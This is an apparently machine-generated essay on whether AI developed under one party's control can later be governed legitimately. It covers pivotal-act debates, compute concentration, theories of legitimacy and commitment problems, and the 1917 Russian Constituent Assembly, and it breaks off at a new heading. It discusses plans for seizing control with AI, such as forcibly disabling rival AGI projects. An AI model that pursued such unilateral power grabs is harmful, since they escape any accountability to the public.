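# Can Advanced AI Built Under Concentrated Control Come to Be Governed Legitimately by Many?

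## The claim, its three versions and how to test them

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, comes from a handful of companies. Several of them are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, and then superintelligence, which would far outdo the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Whoever succeeds first may hold a great deal of power over everyone else. Some people who agree hope that one company, government or alliance will keep control only while the technology is dangerous, and then pass it to a wider body. Critics answer that institutions that develop under one party's control do not come to be governed by many people, whatever their founders intended.

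The dispute is about history and political theory at least as much as computer science. Revolutionary parties and occupying armies have also promised to share power later, and some of them did. Comparing these cases requires a few terms. A party has *unilateral control* when it can decide without the agreement of the people its decisions affect. An institution is *participatory* when those people can choose, overrule or remove the ones who decide. Governance is *pluralistic* when, in addition, groups with different values and interests each hold real power and none can shut out the rest. The *holder* is the party that has unilateral control at the start. A *handover* occurs when the holder passes its decision-making power to a wider body that it cannot overrule.

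### Stabilise first, share later

Nate Soares set out the case for waiting in 2022. Soares then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Ideally, Soares wrote, a competent worldwide collaboration would steer the transition to AGI. But no such collaboration existed, and Soares expected committees to do the job badly, so the task would fall to whoever was in a position to prevent a catastrophe. Soares argued that this small group should end the immediate danger, then leave the question of what the future ought to look like to some healthy collective process with room for moral growth. The group should not lock in its own values, because we would not be grateful today if the Romans had locked in theirs.

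Soares had several reasons to expect the group to do so. Once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, there is time to study the options. A team that has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, has already shown a high degree of competence and sanity. Researchers in the field have long thought about how to keep their own preferences out of the outcome. And most people, on reflection, would rather leave room for moral growth than freeze their present opinions. These are reasons to trust the people in charge, but they don't give anybody else a way to hold those people to their word. That leaves the commitment problem, in which others doubt a promise to share power later because the promiser will gain by breaking it once strong enough.

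Earlier the same year Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had argued against a plan of this kind in *Pivotal act intentions*. In the version Critch had in mind, a pivotal act is one in which the first team with a safe AGI forcibly shuts down every other AGI project, for instance by destroying the chips they run on. The argument for it is that AGI could cause human extinction, and if the first team lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system, so the first team must disable the others. Critch accepted the premises, except that the world, not the team, would be letting the other projects continue. Critch argued that the world can act too, because well before AGI a company will have surprising capabilities that it can show to neutral and influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate. Critch even agreed that humanity should have some means of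 shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, as long as AGI companies were not the ones planning it.

Critch argues that most of the harm comes before any act. A team that means to coerce the rest of the world must hire people who can tolerate that stance. These people and outsiders will trust each other little, and as the team grows, its members will start to suspect one another. Rival companies will hear of the plan from departing staff, become alarmed and race harder. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that a chief executive who employs such people would worry that one of them might slip out with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company, for the greater good. This argument is narrower than the claim that no handover can follow, but it gives that claim a mechanism, since the people and habits that help an organisation seize control are poorly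 suited to giving it up.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more infectious or more deadly, despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulating it. He doubted that demonstrations of AI would do better. Critch answered that Wentworth was considering the act but ignoring the effects of intending it. Wentworth agreed that the intention has downsides, but thought they were far outweighed by how much easier it is to act alone than to get many governments to act together. Another commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* asked what the team would do the day after the act, since every government would consider it an enemy and would destroy it unless it could hold them off.

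That question matters for the handover because if a team can hold off every government, no government can force it to keep a promise. Wentworth's comparison is about the chance of stopping rival projects, and a reader could accept it fully and still expect nobody to share power afterwards.

Critch's own alternative has the same difficulty. Critch preferred a process that was spread over several institutions and states and could happen piecemeal, and sketched an "AI immune system" consisting of far more secure computers everywhere and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to disable any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked who would control this system, how it would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. These questions were fair because anything strong enough to stop dangerous AI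 everywhere is a great concentration of power. Dividing that power among several states at the outset makes abuse harder but does not rule it out.

Both camps have since moved. Soares and Yudkowsky now argue for an international ban, which gives governments the role once given to a single team. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for strict monitoring and enforcement and cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. Others have taken up the idea of sharing later. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what happens if progress is so fast that the first AGI project becomes a world government in all but name. The project might give power back, "but that would be the project's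 choice". The note therefore tentatively favours an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a certain number of years. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), describes the destination of such an interim more loosely, as a waystation society that is safe from catastrophe and keeps many futures open while people reflect on which they want. MacAskill wants its structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but leaves for later essays what it would look like in practice, including who would hold power.

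Leaders of AI companies now also use the language of democracy. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote as head of OpenAI that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone. He also foresaw periods when OpenAI might have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience, and presumably OpenAI would judge when they had begun. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that Altman offers access to AI, which leaves OpenAI free to remain a central provider. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in November 2026. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Taken literally, this rules out putting security first and leaving legitimacy for later.

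The newer critics object to the starting point. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, object that a few people at very few companies are choosing whether to build AGI at all, a choice that belongs to the public. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) makes a similar complaint about how AI is designed, but grants that no one should give an unverified stranger the means to make a pathogen. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats warnings about AI's dangers as a bid for authority, because they cast the builders of AI as humanity's reluctant guardians and so deflect democratic oversight. This is a reason to distrust the builders, but their warnings could still be true even if they are convenient for the people who give them.

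### Who builds frontier AI, and who can overrule the builders

Industry produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. The United States produced 59 notable models and China 35. Computing power is a better guide to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025, which have wide margins of error, are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together these come to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the world. All five developers are American companies or parts of American companies.

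Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use.

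These developers have unilateral control over what to train, what values to train into it, when to release it and to whom. They do not yet have unilateral control in general, because several parties can still stop them. The most obvious is their own government, which, as Forethought points out, has far more hard power than any company and can monitor a developer or take it over by force. The companies that rent them data centres could withhold computing power. Investors and staff can also constrain them, sometimes more than the formal rules do. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave together and Microsoft offered to hire them. The board gave way, and O'Sullivan concludes that Microsoft's leverage decided the outcome. Anthropic gained public shareholders when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting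 humans to 'surrender' to AI* (2026) reports.

Most of the people affected are missing from this list. American voters can act, slowly, through their government, but a farmer in Kenya has no such recourse. Amodei has acknowledged the problem more than once. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports his unease at how suddenly and accidentally power in the industry became concentrated, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies are themselves a tier of risk and that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

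### Three versions of the claim

The claim that institutions built under one party's control cannot later become participatory can mean at least three things, and much of the argument over it comes from switching between these meanings.

The *impossibility* version is that no handover ever happens. The usual argument for it is path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so an institution tends to stay as its founders built it. It hires people who like it as it is, writes its procedures around a single decision-maker and makes others depend on that person. One clear handover by a holder with real unilateral control would refute this version. Its defenders may reply to any example that the holder was under pressure and had no choice. That may be true, but then they have abandoned the impossibility version for a different claim.

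That different claim is the *pressure* version: a handover is unlikely unless somebody outside can refuse to cooperate with the holder or punish it. That somebody could be a general, an opposition movement, a foreign patron or a tax-paying public. A single example can't settle this claim, which has to be tested against the pattern across many cases. It would be wrong if holders kept their promises about as often when nobody could make them as when somebody could. If it is right, there is more reason for hope than if a handover were impossible, but the question becomes whether anyone will still be able to put pressure on the holder of a very advanced AI.

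According to the *origin* version, power may really pass to the many, but the result is still illegitimate because of how it began. On this view, the holder wronged the people it excluded from the decisive choices, and a later vote on arrangements they had no part in making does not undo that wrong. History alone cannot settle this claim, because it is about who has a right to rule.

### Legitimacy by origin and by conduct

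Legitimacy here means the right to rule. Many governments have had power without it, and a popular ruler may lack it too. It might depend on how an institution began or on how it now acts and answers to people. Philosophers have long debated these two possibilities in relation to states.

David Hume observed in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that almost every government on record began in usurpation, conquest or both, with no pretence of fair consent. He was answering writers who traced the duty to obey back to an original agreement. He also denied that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in its country. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice of leaving, just as a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by not jumping overboard. Hume argued instead that people have a duty to obey because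 society could not survive without obedience, and that time reconciles a nation to rulers it first regarded as usurpers.

If a bad beginning ruled out legitimacy, hardly any government would be legitimate. Many people take this to refute the origin version, but A. John Simmons accepts the conclusion. In "Justification and Legitimacy" (1999), he distinguishes justifying a state from showing that it is legitimate, which defenders of the state tend to conflate. Justifying a state means showing that having it is better than having none, while showing that it is legitimate means showing that it has a right to impose duties on particular people. For Simmons, following John Locke, that right requires their actual consent. Good conduct cannot replace consent, just as a builder who mends a stranger's roof unasked has no right to send a bill, however good the work. Since few people have consented to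 their states, Simmons holds that existing states, even decent ones, are not legitimate in this sense, though there may be good reasons to support them.

Simmons's view is harder on a future AI authority than Hume's, but it doesn't rule out legitimacy forever. The authority would lack consent, which people can give later. They must also be able to withhold it, as the sleeper on Hume's ship could not. If the holder of a superintelligence asks the world to ratify its arrangements and people have nowhere else to go, their agreement does very little to make its authority legitimate.

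In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard for institutions that stand above states. Such an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, but that is not enough. It must also avoid serious injustice, provide at least as much benefit as any feasible alternative would, and live up to its own declared goals and procedures. It must release enough reliable information for outsiders to check these things, contest its goals and press for their revision. Buchanan and Keohane thought global democracy was too much to demand at present, and wanted a standard that people could use while still disagreeing about justice. Most of the standard concerns conduct, so an institution that began under one state's control could come to meet it. Buchanan does give some weight to origins. *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination*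 (2004) would deny recognition to a new state that arose by overthrowing a legitimate one.

Hume's point seems to me to refute the view that a unilateral beginning always taints what follows. Another reason to reject that view is that somebody has to decide who belongs to the people before they can vote on a constitution, as the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings remarked in 1956. No vote can settle that question without an electorate already in place, so every constituent assembly (a body elected to write a constitution) rests on some unilateral choice. But the origin version keeps some force where the beginning still affects the present. A holder of advanced AI might choose who takes part in the later process, set its agenda and train the systems that advise the participants. Once the participants can revisit those choices, the origin becomes a matter of history. Until then, the holder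 is still deciding, and the fault lies in present conduct as much as in the past.

An institution can allow real participation and still lack legitimacy. A club may let its members vote and remove its officers while ruling over people who are not members. The coalition of democracies that Forethought prefers to a global democracy would face this objection. Forethought estimates in its note that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, and that including all eight billion adds only about one more. But the number of people represented gives the billions left out no reason to obey. A majority can also use fair votes to persecute a minority. The institution is then participatory but not pluralistic, and few would say it has a right to do so.

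People can also regard an authority as legitimate without directly controlling it. Litigants cannot vote a judge out in the middle of a case, and the public does not elect most central bankers, but many people accept that both have rightful authority within limits that a legislature can change. Much of what is called participation also leaves control unchanged. "Democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control," Lazar and Pascal write, because whoever accepts the inputs sets the agenda and decides where they are welcome. For example, a company can learn from consulting a million users and remain free to ignore what they say.

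### Six questions for every case

History contains many promises to share power, but they are easy to misread. Some supposed holders of power never had much control, and some celebrated handovers transferred very little. The following questions distinguish cases that are relevant to the claim from those that only appear to be.

1. **Who held control?** A party that had to bargain from the beginning was never a holder in the full sense, and its later generosity cannot refute the impossibility version.
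2. **What did the holder promise, and by when?** A named body and a fixed date let everyone see a breach. A promise to share power when conditions are right lets the holder judge the conditions.
3. **Who could still refuse or punish the holder?** The answer may be an army, a workforce, a foreign government, a court or nobody. The pressure version stands or falls on it.
4. **What power passed, and to whom?** An elected assembly without command of the money or the soldiers may have received only the right to speak. It matters also whether the new body included people who disagreed with the holder.
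5. **Could the holder take it back?** A handover that the holder can reverse is a loan. This can remain so for years without anyone noticing, if the holder happens to be content with what the new body does.
6. **Did those excluded at the start come to accept the result?** Their acceptance does not amount to legitimacy, since people get used to many things, but it is evidence where they were free to object and had the means to change the terms. It is weaker evidence where the holder can shape what they think. Amodei's warning, which Axios quotes, includes the possibility that AI companies might use their products to "brainwash" their own users.

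## Why those in control keep it, and why some give it up

Someone who holds power may sincerely promise to share it and still have all of it decades later. Social scientists have proposed several explanations for why control tends to stay in the same hands, and several for why it sometimes passes to others. These explanations differ on when a handover happens, who gains from it and whether it lasts, so the historical cases can help us choose between them.

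### How leaders become hard to replace

In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that a few leaders end up controlling every large organisation, however democratic its rules. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged until 1907. Its members believed in equality and elected their officials, so if a few people came to dominate even this party, other organisations were unlikely to avoid the same outcome.

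The process begins innocently, with ten thousand people who cannot settle their business in one meeting and so elect delegates. At first the members control these delegates closely. The early leagues of Italian farm workers, for example, let nobody negotiate wages without written authorization signed by every member. But the work soon requires knowledge of law, finance and parliamentary procedure that members with other jobs have no time to acquire, so they hire full-time officials. The officials learn how to run a meeting, word a motion and avoid an awkward question, and they control the party's newspapers. In some German branches, officials took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress.

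Eventually the members need their leaders more than the leaders need them. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a dispute with ordinary members about the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. This can happen without bad motives. Michels thought the principal cause was that organisations cannot do without skilled leaders, and concluded: "Who says organization, says oligarchy." This is a problem for Soares's hope that a competent team would hand over power, because competence makes a team hard to replace. If Michels was right, we should expect a new assembly to keep depending on the holder's officials for its information and agenda, even after the law has made the assembly supreme.

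Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticizes Michels but grants that professional functionaries tend to take over large parties. Michels called this tendency an iron law, but one trade union became the standard counterexample. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, studies the International Typographical Union, the union of North American printers. Two active parties competed for office inside it, according to AcaWiki's summary of the book, *Union democracy*. Lipset (1988) later wrote that the union's existence showed the iron law "was not made of iron". The researchers interviewed 434 ordinary members in New York, as well as shop chairmen and the local leaders of both parties. They sampled whole printing shops so that they could compare similar men in different surroundings, and found large and consistent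 differences between them. Apathy was therefore not a fixed trait of the masses, though Michels had tended to assume it was.

The union's opposition party kept a second group of experienced people ready to take over, so no leader was indispensable. However, the union had grown out of local unions that already guarded their independence, so no one ever had unilateral control of it. The case refutes Michels's law, but it does not show that anyone who had such control gave it up. It does suggest that a handover is more likely to last where a rival organisation already exists and does not owe its position to whoever holds control.

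### Why early arrangements last

Michels explains how leaders entrench themselves, but path dependence can also entrench an arrangement that nobody particularly wanted. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) uses the term narrowly, for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely.

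Pierson illustrates this with an urn that contains one red ball and one black. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from a half to two thirds, and after a second red it is three quarters. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, one more can shift the proportions by only about one percentage point. The proportions therefore settle, but at a level nobody could have predicted at the start.

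Pierson takes four causes of such behaviour from the economist Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies. An organisation that has paid heavily to set up one system has a reason to keep using it. Its staff get better at working with that system, other organisations adapt to it, and newcomers adopt it because they expect it to win. A fifth cause is specific to politics. People in authority can rewrite the rules to give themselves more authority, which may turn a small initial advantage into a very large one.

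Some economists object that markets correct such errors, because investors will back a better technology if it promises enough profit in the long run. Pierson answers that nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for one. Dissatisfied citizens also cannot change governments as easily as customers change shops, and it is often hard to tell which part of a political system caused a bad result.

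His evidence is stronger on the survival of organisations than on who controls them. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had once enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (or half that for single-sex associations). In the late 1990s, 26 were still above that threshold. But an association can last for a century while control of it changes hands many times. The urn model also leaves out a determined holder, who can accept the difficulty of changing course. Path dependence makes a handover harder the longer the holder waits, which is a serious objection to stabilising first and sharing later, but it does not make a handover impossible. It would also protect a participatory institution once people had got used to it. The cases should therefore show that early handovers go further than late ones, and that late ones keep much of the holder's staff and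 procedure.

### When a promise to share power holds

Even if changing course were easy, the commitment problem would remain. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, used this problem to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them. The poor can rarely organise a revolt, but an event such as an economic crisis occasionally brings them together. A frightened elite can offer them money, but everybody knows it can stop paying once the crowds have gone home, so the offer does not remove the threat. The vote is worth more to the crowd because it changes who will make decisions after the crisis has passed.

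The same problem applies in the other direction, because a ruler who would gladly give up power for a pension has no way to enforce payment afterwards. In explaining the economics prize it gave to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cites a commitment problem as a reason inefficient institutions often persist.

The holder of a system has reason to keep a promise to share its value when the partners can withhold more than they were promised. If the system is worth 100 and the holder has promised the partners 40, keeping the promise leaves the holder with 60. When the partners can withhold inputs worth 60, breaking the promise leaves only 40, so the holder keeps it. When they can withhold only 10, breaking it leaves 90, so the holder does better by breaking it.

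Let *V* be the value of the system, *p* the value its holder promised to partners, and *w* the value those partners can withhold or destroy. The holder is left with *V − p* after keeping the promise and *V − w* after breaking it, so the promise holds when *w* is at least as large as *p*.

*V* drops out, so a more valuable system doesn't increase the holder's temptation to break the promise as long as the promise is a fixed sum. But a promise to share power is usually for a proportion. If the partners are promised 40 percent and the system grows to be worth 1,000, the holder owes them 400, and the 60 they can withhold is no longer enough to protect them. Partners must also be willing to act together. If six of them supply 10 each and only one dares to stop, the holder loses only 10. People who supply nothing have no protection, however small the promise, so it matters a great deal whether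 advanced AI reduces what people can withhold.

This arithmetic leaves out conscience. A holder would keep its promise even in the second case if breaking it would feel like a loss of more than 30. Soares is in effect betting on such a holder, but outsiders cannot measure its conscience, and the holder's successor may have less.

Repeated dealings help when the partners deliver first and the holder pays later. Suppose the partners supply their 60 every year. A holder that cheats gains 40 in the first year, then gets 40 instead of 60 in every later year. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on *d*, the weight between 0 and 1 that the holder gives next year relative to this one, allowing for the chance that the relationship will end. The promise holds when *d × w* is at least *p*, which here means *d* must be at least two thirds. If the partners can withhold only 10, the promise fails however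 patient the holder is.

The English Crown was in the more favourable position, because it needed its lenders again for each new war with France. Limiting its own power made the Crown more capable because, according to the Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power*, the government could borrow far more at far lower cost once lenders were certain of repayment.

A holder may also share power because it fears losing it. If the partners can withhold only 10, as in the earlier example, and a rival may take over, a holder that breaks its promise has 90 while it rules and nothing when it does not. A holder that accepts rules guaranteeing a share to whoever is out of office has 60 while it rules and 40 afterwards. Sharing becomes the better choice once the chance of being out of power exceeds three in seven, or about 43 percent. But the guarantee is worthless unless the rival keeps to the rules too,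 either because somebody can enforce them or because the rival fears losing power in turn.

*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) formalizes this idea with a model in which competitive elections are a better way for ruling elites to share power than the alternatives. The result does not depend on binding promises, redistribution or the threat of revolt. Michels observed something similar inside parties, where old leaders admitted newcomers to prevent a takeover. In both cases, power goes to rivals, who are usually few. If insurance explains a handover, those who gave up power should have faced credible competitors and been unsure of their own future. But a party may also concede while it is still strong enough to expect to win elections, as Taiwan's ruling party did.

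In Dragu and Polborn's (2021) model, officials who expect punishment after their ruler falls put little effort into illegal orders. The ruler may then prefer a legal policy that they carry out well to an illegal one that they carry out badly. This restrains the ruler only if enough officials expect the others to put in little effort too.

### Why a leader may want to be removable

Someone who can freely break promises has a harder time recruiting supporters. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models this problem with leaders who compete to rule an island that yields an income. A leader needs captains to win a battle, and they will fight only if they expect a share of the income afterwards. But a leader who has won doesn't need them until the next challenger arrives, and so is tempted not to pay them.

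An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so a cheated captain can only withdraw his own support. If the captains meet at a court, the leader cannot cheat one without losing the trust of all. Myerson calls the court weak if its members can only refuse to fight for the leader when the next challenger comes, and strong if they can bring the leader down immediately.

In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. An absolute leader can recruit nobody if the captains expect rivals to bring more than about 12 supporters. A weak court raises that limit to about 16, and a strong one to about 38. When leaders with strong courts compete, each ends up with 30 captains and pays them 75 of the 90. A leader with a weak court cannot match that, because cheating everyone and keeping the whole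 90 until the next challenge is worth 360 to him after discounting, while keeping his promises to any number of captains is worth at most about 109. The captains can work this out, so none of them joins. An ambitious leader therefore gains by creating a body that has the power to remove him.

Under Myerson's formula, a leader with a weak court can credibly promise to pay out only a limited share of income, and the limit falls as challengers become rarer. If the leader has an even chance in each battle, the limit is 40 percent when a challenger comes every five years and about 8 percent when one comes every hundred. A holder that had permanently ended all competition would have no reason to keep promises that only a weak court protected. A body meant to enforce those promises would need the power to remove the holder without waiting for an outside rival, so an advisory council would not be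 enough. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, reaches a compatible conclusion about dictatorships, where institutions restrain the leader only if they give other members of the elite access to the state and so strengthen potential challengers.

Even a strong court protects only the people whose mistreatment its members care about. The members also may not want to admit more people. If the captains share the income equally, each newcomer reduces everyone else's portion, and in the example the ruling group settles at 18 instead of 30. The first step away from one-man rule can therefore produce a small group with good reasons to stay small. Myerson points out that rights which began as guarantees for a ruler's supporters, such as those in English common law, later spread to more of the population, and that military competition often drove the extension of political rights. Extending rights in this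 way requires a ruler who still needs large numbers of people.

Stalin is an obvious difficulty for Myerson's model, since he destroyed many of his own supporters. Myerson answers that an established tyrant can spread so much suspicion that nobody dares to coordinate, and that the early supporters must have failed to foresee this. That may be true, but it means the protection can fail when early supporters misjudge their leader. If the model is right about the usual case, we should expect leaders mostly to keep promises to members of a body that can remove them from power, and to break promises to people outside it. We should also expect leaders to accept such a body before victory, while they still need recruits, but rarely afterwards.

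### Rulers who lose control by mistake

All these explanations of sharing assume that the holder knows what it is doing. In *Democracy by mistake*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman (2020) doubted that this was usual. He examined 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions of the term. He counted a choice as a mistake if another feasible one would have served the ruler's aims better. On average across the definitions, democratisation was deliberate in 23 percent of the episodes. In 3 percent the ruler fell without making any clear mistake, and in the remaining 74 percent at least one mistake by the ruler or the ruling group helped to bring democracy about.

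Some of these rulers conceded too little. Louis-Philippe of France refused to add even fifty or a hundred thousand voters to the roll because he would not give up his majority, and he lost his throne in 1848. Others conceded too much, like Mikhail Gorbachev, who meant to reinvigorate the Communist Party. Augusto Pinochet of Chile was certain he would win the 1988 plebiscite. His team had seen a fraudulent election disgrace Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines, and decided that their best defence was to make fraud impossible. According to other members of the junta, Pinochet demanded a state of emergency after he lost, and they refused.

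That refusal shows why pressure is still needed even when rulers make mistakes. Pinochet's misjudgement mattered because his colleagues could still say no to him. Treisman found popular unrest before at least three quarters of the episodes, but only about 5 percent fitted Acemoglu and Robinson's full account, in which an elite extends the vote to make its promise of redistribution credible. South Africa in 1994 was the clearest example. Often the crowds overthrew the ruler instead, or were protesting about something else, such as a stolen election. The idea that rulers share power to motivate people to fight also fitted only about 5 percent. About 16 percent fitted a compromise after a long and inconclusive struggle, which gives some support to the view that rulers share power with rivals they cannot defeat.

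Mistakes are easier to recognise in hindsight, so Treisman had an assistant classify 14 of the episodes from the same sources without seeing his results. Both identified the same 12 cases of democracy by mistake. A more serious limitation is that he studied only episodes in which democratisation occurred, so his figures don't show how often a ruler's mistake leads to democracy. Many such mistakes have presumably led to another dictator. Almost a quarter of the episodes were deliberate, so rulers do sometimes choose to share power. In about two thirds of those deliberate cases, the reasons lay outside the theories he tested and included foreign occupation and international pressure.

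People skilled enough to win power still make many errors in keeping it. One reason may be that, as Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe, dictators almost always end up short of information and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. A better-informed ruler would presumably make fewer mistakes, making the most common route in Treisman's study less likely.

We can distinguish a deliberate handover of power from a mistake by what the rulers expected at the time, but not by the outcome alone, because in both cases they give up power and the public gets a vote. Rulers who shared power to avert a revolt should have feared one, and those who shared it to protect themselves in opposition should have thought they might soon be there. Rulers who gave up power by mistake will usually have expected to stay in charge, and will often have tried to reverse the concession when they found they were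 wrong.

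## Russia 1917 and Portugal 1974: two seizures of power that promised an elected assembly

In Russia in 1917 and in Portugal in 1974, a small group overthrew the government by force, promised a constituent assembly, and let the election go ahead. In both countries the voters preferred other people. The Russian group closed the assembly after a single sitting. In Portugal, some of the officers in charge tried to sideline the assembly, but it finished its work, and the officers lost the last of their special powers eight years after the coup.

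Shain and Linz (1995), in *Provisional governments*, observe that rulers who take power by revolution or coup usually call themselves provisional and promise free elections within a short time. They need to because, as *The Role of Interim Governments* points out, they have no democratic mandate until contested elections take place. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the promise alone.

### An election the Bolsheviks lost

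When the Tsar abdicated in March 1917, a provisional government took over and promised a constituent assembly, but it kept putting off the election. The Bolsheviks, a Marxist party under Vladimir Lenin, attacked the government for the delay. On 7 November they seized the capital, Petrograd, in the name of the soviets, the councils that workers, soldiers and peasants had been electing since the spring. This became known as the October Revolution because Russia's calendar was then thirteen days behind the Western one. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Constituent Assembly (Russia)*, the new government at first also called itself provisional and said it would submit to the assembly.

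Lenin wanted to postpone the Constituent Assembly election until people had felt the effects of the new government's decrees, but most of the party leadership thought it was too late and overruled him, according to Fifth International's *Soviets or Parliament?*. Voting began on 25 November, eighteen days after the seizure of power. The totals vary because the records are incomplete. The Presidential Library's *Elections to the Constituent Assembly began* gives 44.4 million voters in 67 districts. The Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), whose support came mainly from peasants, won between 39.5 and 45.5 percent, or up to 58 percent with their allies among the national minorities. The Bolsheviks won between 22.5 and 25 percent.

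Lenin (1919) went through the returns from 54 of the 79 districts and did not dispute that his party had only a quarter of the votes. He argued that it had beaten parties with three quarters of them because of where its supporters were. In Petrograd and Moscow the Bolsheviks had nearly four times as many votes as the SRs. In the armed forces as a whole the two parties were almost level, but on the Northern and Western fronts, closest to the two cities, the Bolsheviks had more than 1.1 million votes and the SRs 420,000. Lenin wrote of the soldiers' support, "If that had not been the case we could not have been victorious." The SRs were strongest in Siberia and the Volga region, where they took 70 percent or more, but voters there could do little to protect an assembly in Petrograd.

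The Constituent Assembly met on 18 January 1918. That day troops fired on a crowd marching in its support. The Bolsheviks asked the deputies to recognise soviet power and the October Revolution. When the SR majority refused to discuss the proposal, the Bolsheviks walked out, followed by their allies, the Left SRs. Towards dawn the sailor commanding the guard told the chairman that his men were tired and that everyone should go home. Lenin (1918) drafted a decree dissolving the assembly, and the executive committee of the soviets passed it that night with two votes against and five abstentions.

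### The case for closing the assembly, and Luxemburg's answer

In mid-December, Lenin (1917) still said in *Meeting Of The All-Russia Central Executive Committee* that, leaving civil war aside, he knew of no better institution than the Constituent Assembly for finding out what the people wanted. About ten days later, in *Theses On The Constituent Assembly*, Lenin (1917) argued that this particular assembly was inadequate. The SRs had submitted a single list of candidates in October and then split, so peasants who supported the Left SRs could not vote for them separately. He added that most people had voted before they could know what the revolution meant, and that a republic of soviets was a higher form of democracy than a parliament. He also argued that a revolt had begun in the south which only force could settle.

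The point about the lists has some weight. Oliver Radkey, a historian who studied the election closely, agreed that older and more moderate figures dominated them. By Lenin's own figures, the Bolsheviks and the Left SRs would together have had a majority if about 55 percent of Russian SR voters had preferred the left wing. Nobody knows whether they did, and the obvious way to find out was to hold another election. Lenin did offer one, but only if the assembly first recognised soviet power without reservation and accepted the government's policy on peace, land and workers' control, which would have left the assembly little to decide.

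The Polish-born Marxist Rosa Luxemburg supported the revolution in *The Russian Revolution*, which she wrote in a German prison in 1918. She even accepted that the assembly was out of date, and thought it followed automatically that the Bolsheviks should have annulled it and called new elections without delay. She conceded more than she needed to, because she mistakenly believed that the voting had taken place before the seizure of power.

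Leon Trotsky, who had organised the seizure, had earlier called it "the salvation of the Constituent Assembly". He now argued that people learn so fast in a revolution that elections are too cumbersome to keep up. That argument applies to any elected assembly, including a newly elected one. In a text that Workers' Liberty reprints, he wrote that Marxists had never been "worshippers of formal democracy". Luxemburg answered that representatives' views keep changing after polling day because the public keeps pressing on them. Her best example was England's Long Parliament, which began by kneeling to the king and ended by executing him. However, the army had expelled many of its members shortly before the trial, which weakens the example.

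Her more lasting argument was that without general elections, a free press and open debate, life in the soviets would wither too, until a few dozen party leaders ruled and now and then invited workers to applaud their speeches. Freedom, she wrote, "is always and exclusively freedom for the one who thinks differently". When Germany faced a similar choice at the end of 1918, she at first opposed a national assembly and called for government by councils, so she was not defending parliaments against revolution. *Rosa Luxemburg, "The Russian revolution"* recounts that scholars still argue about whether she had changed her mind, though her prediction about the soviets doesn't depend on the answer.

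### What became of the soviets

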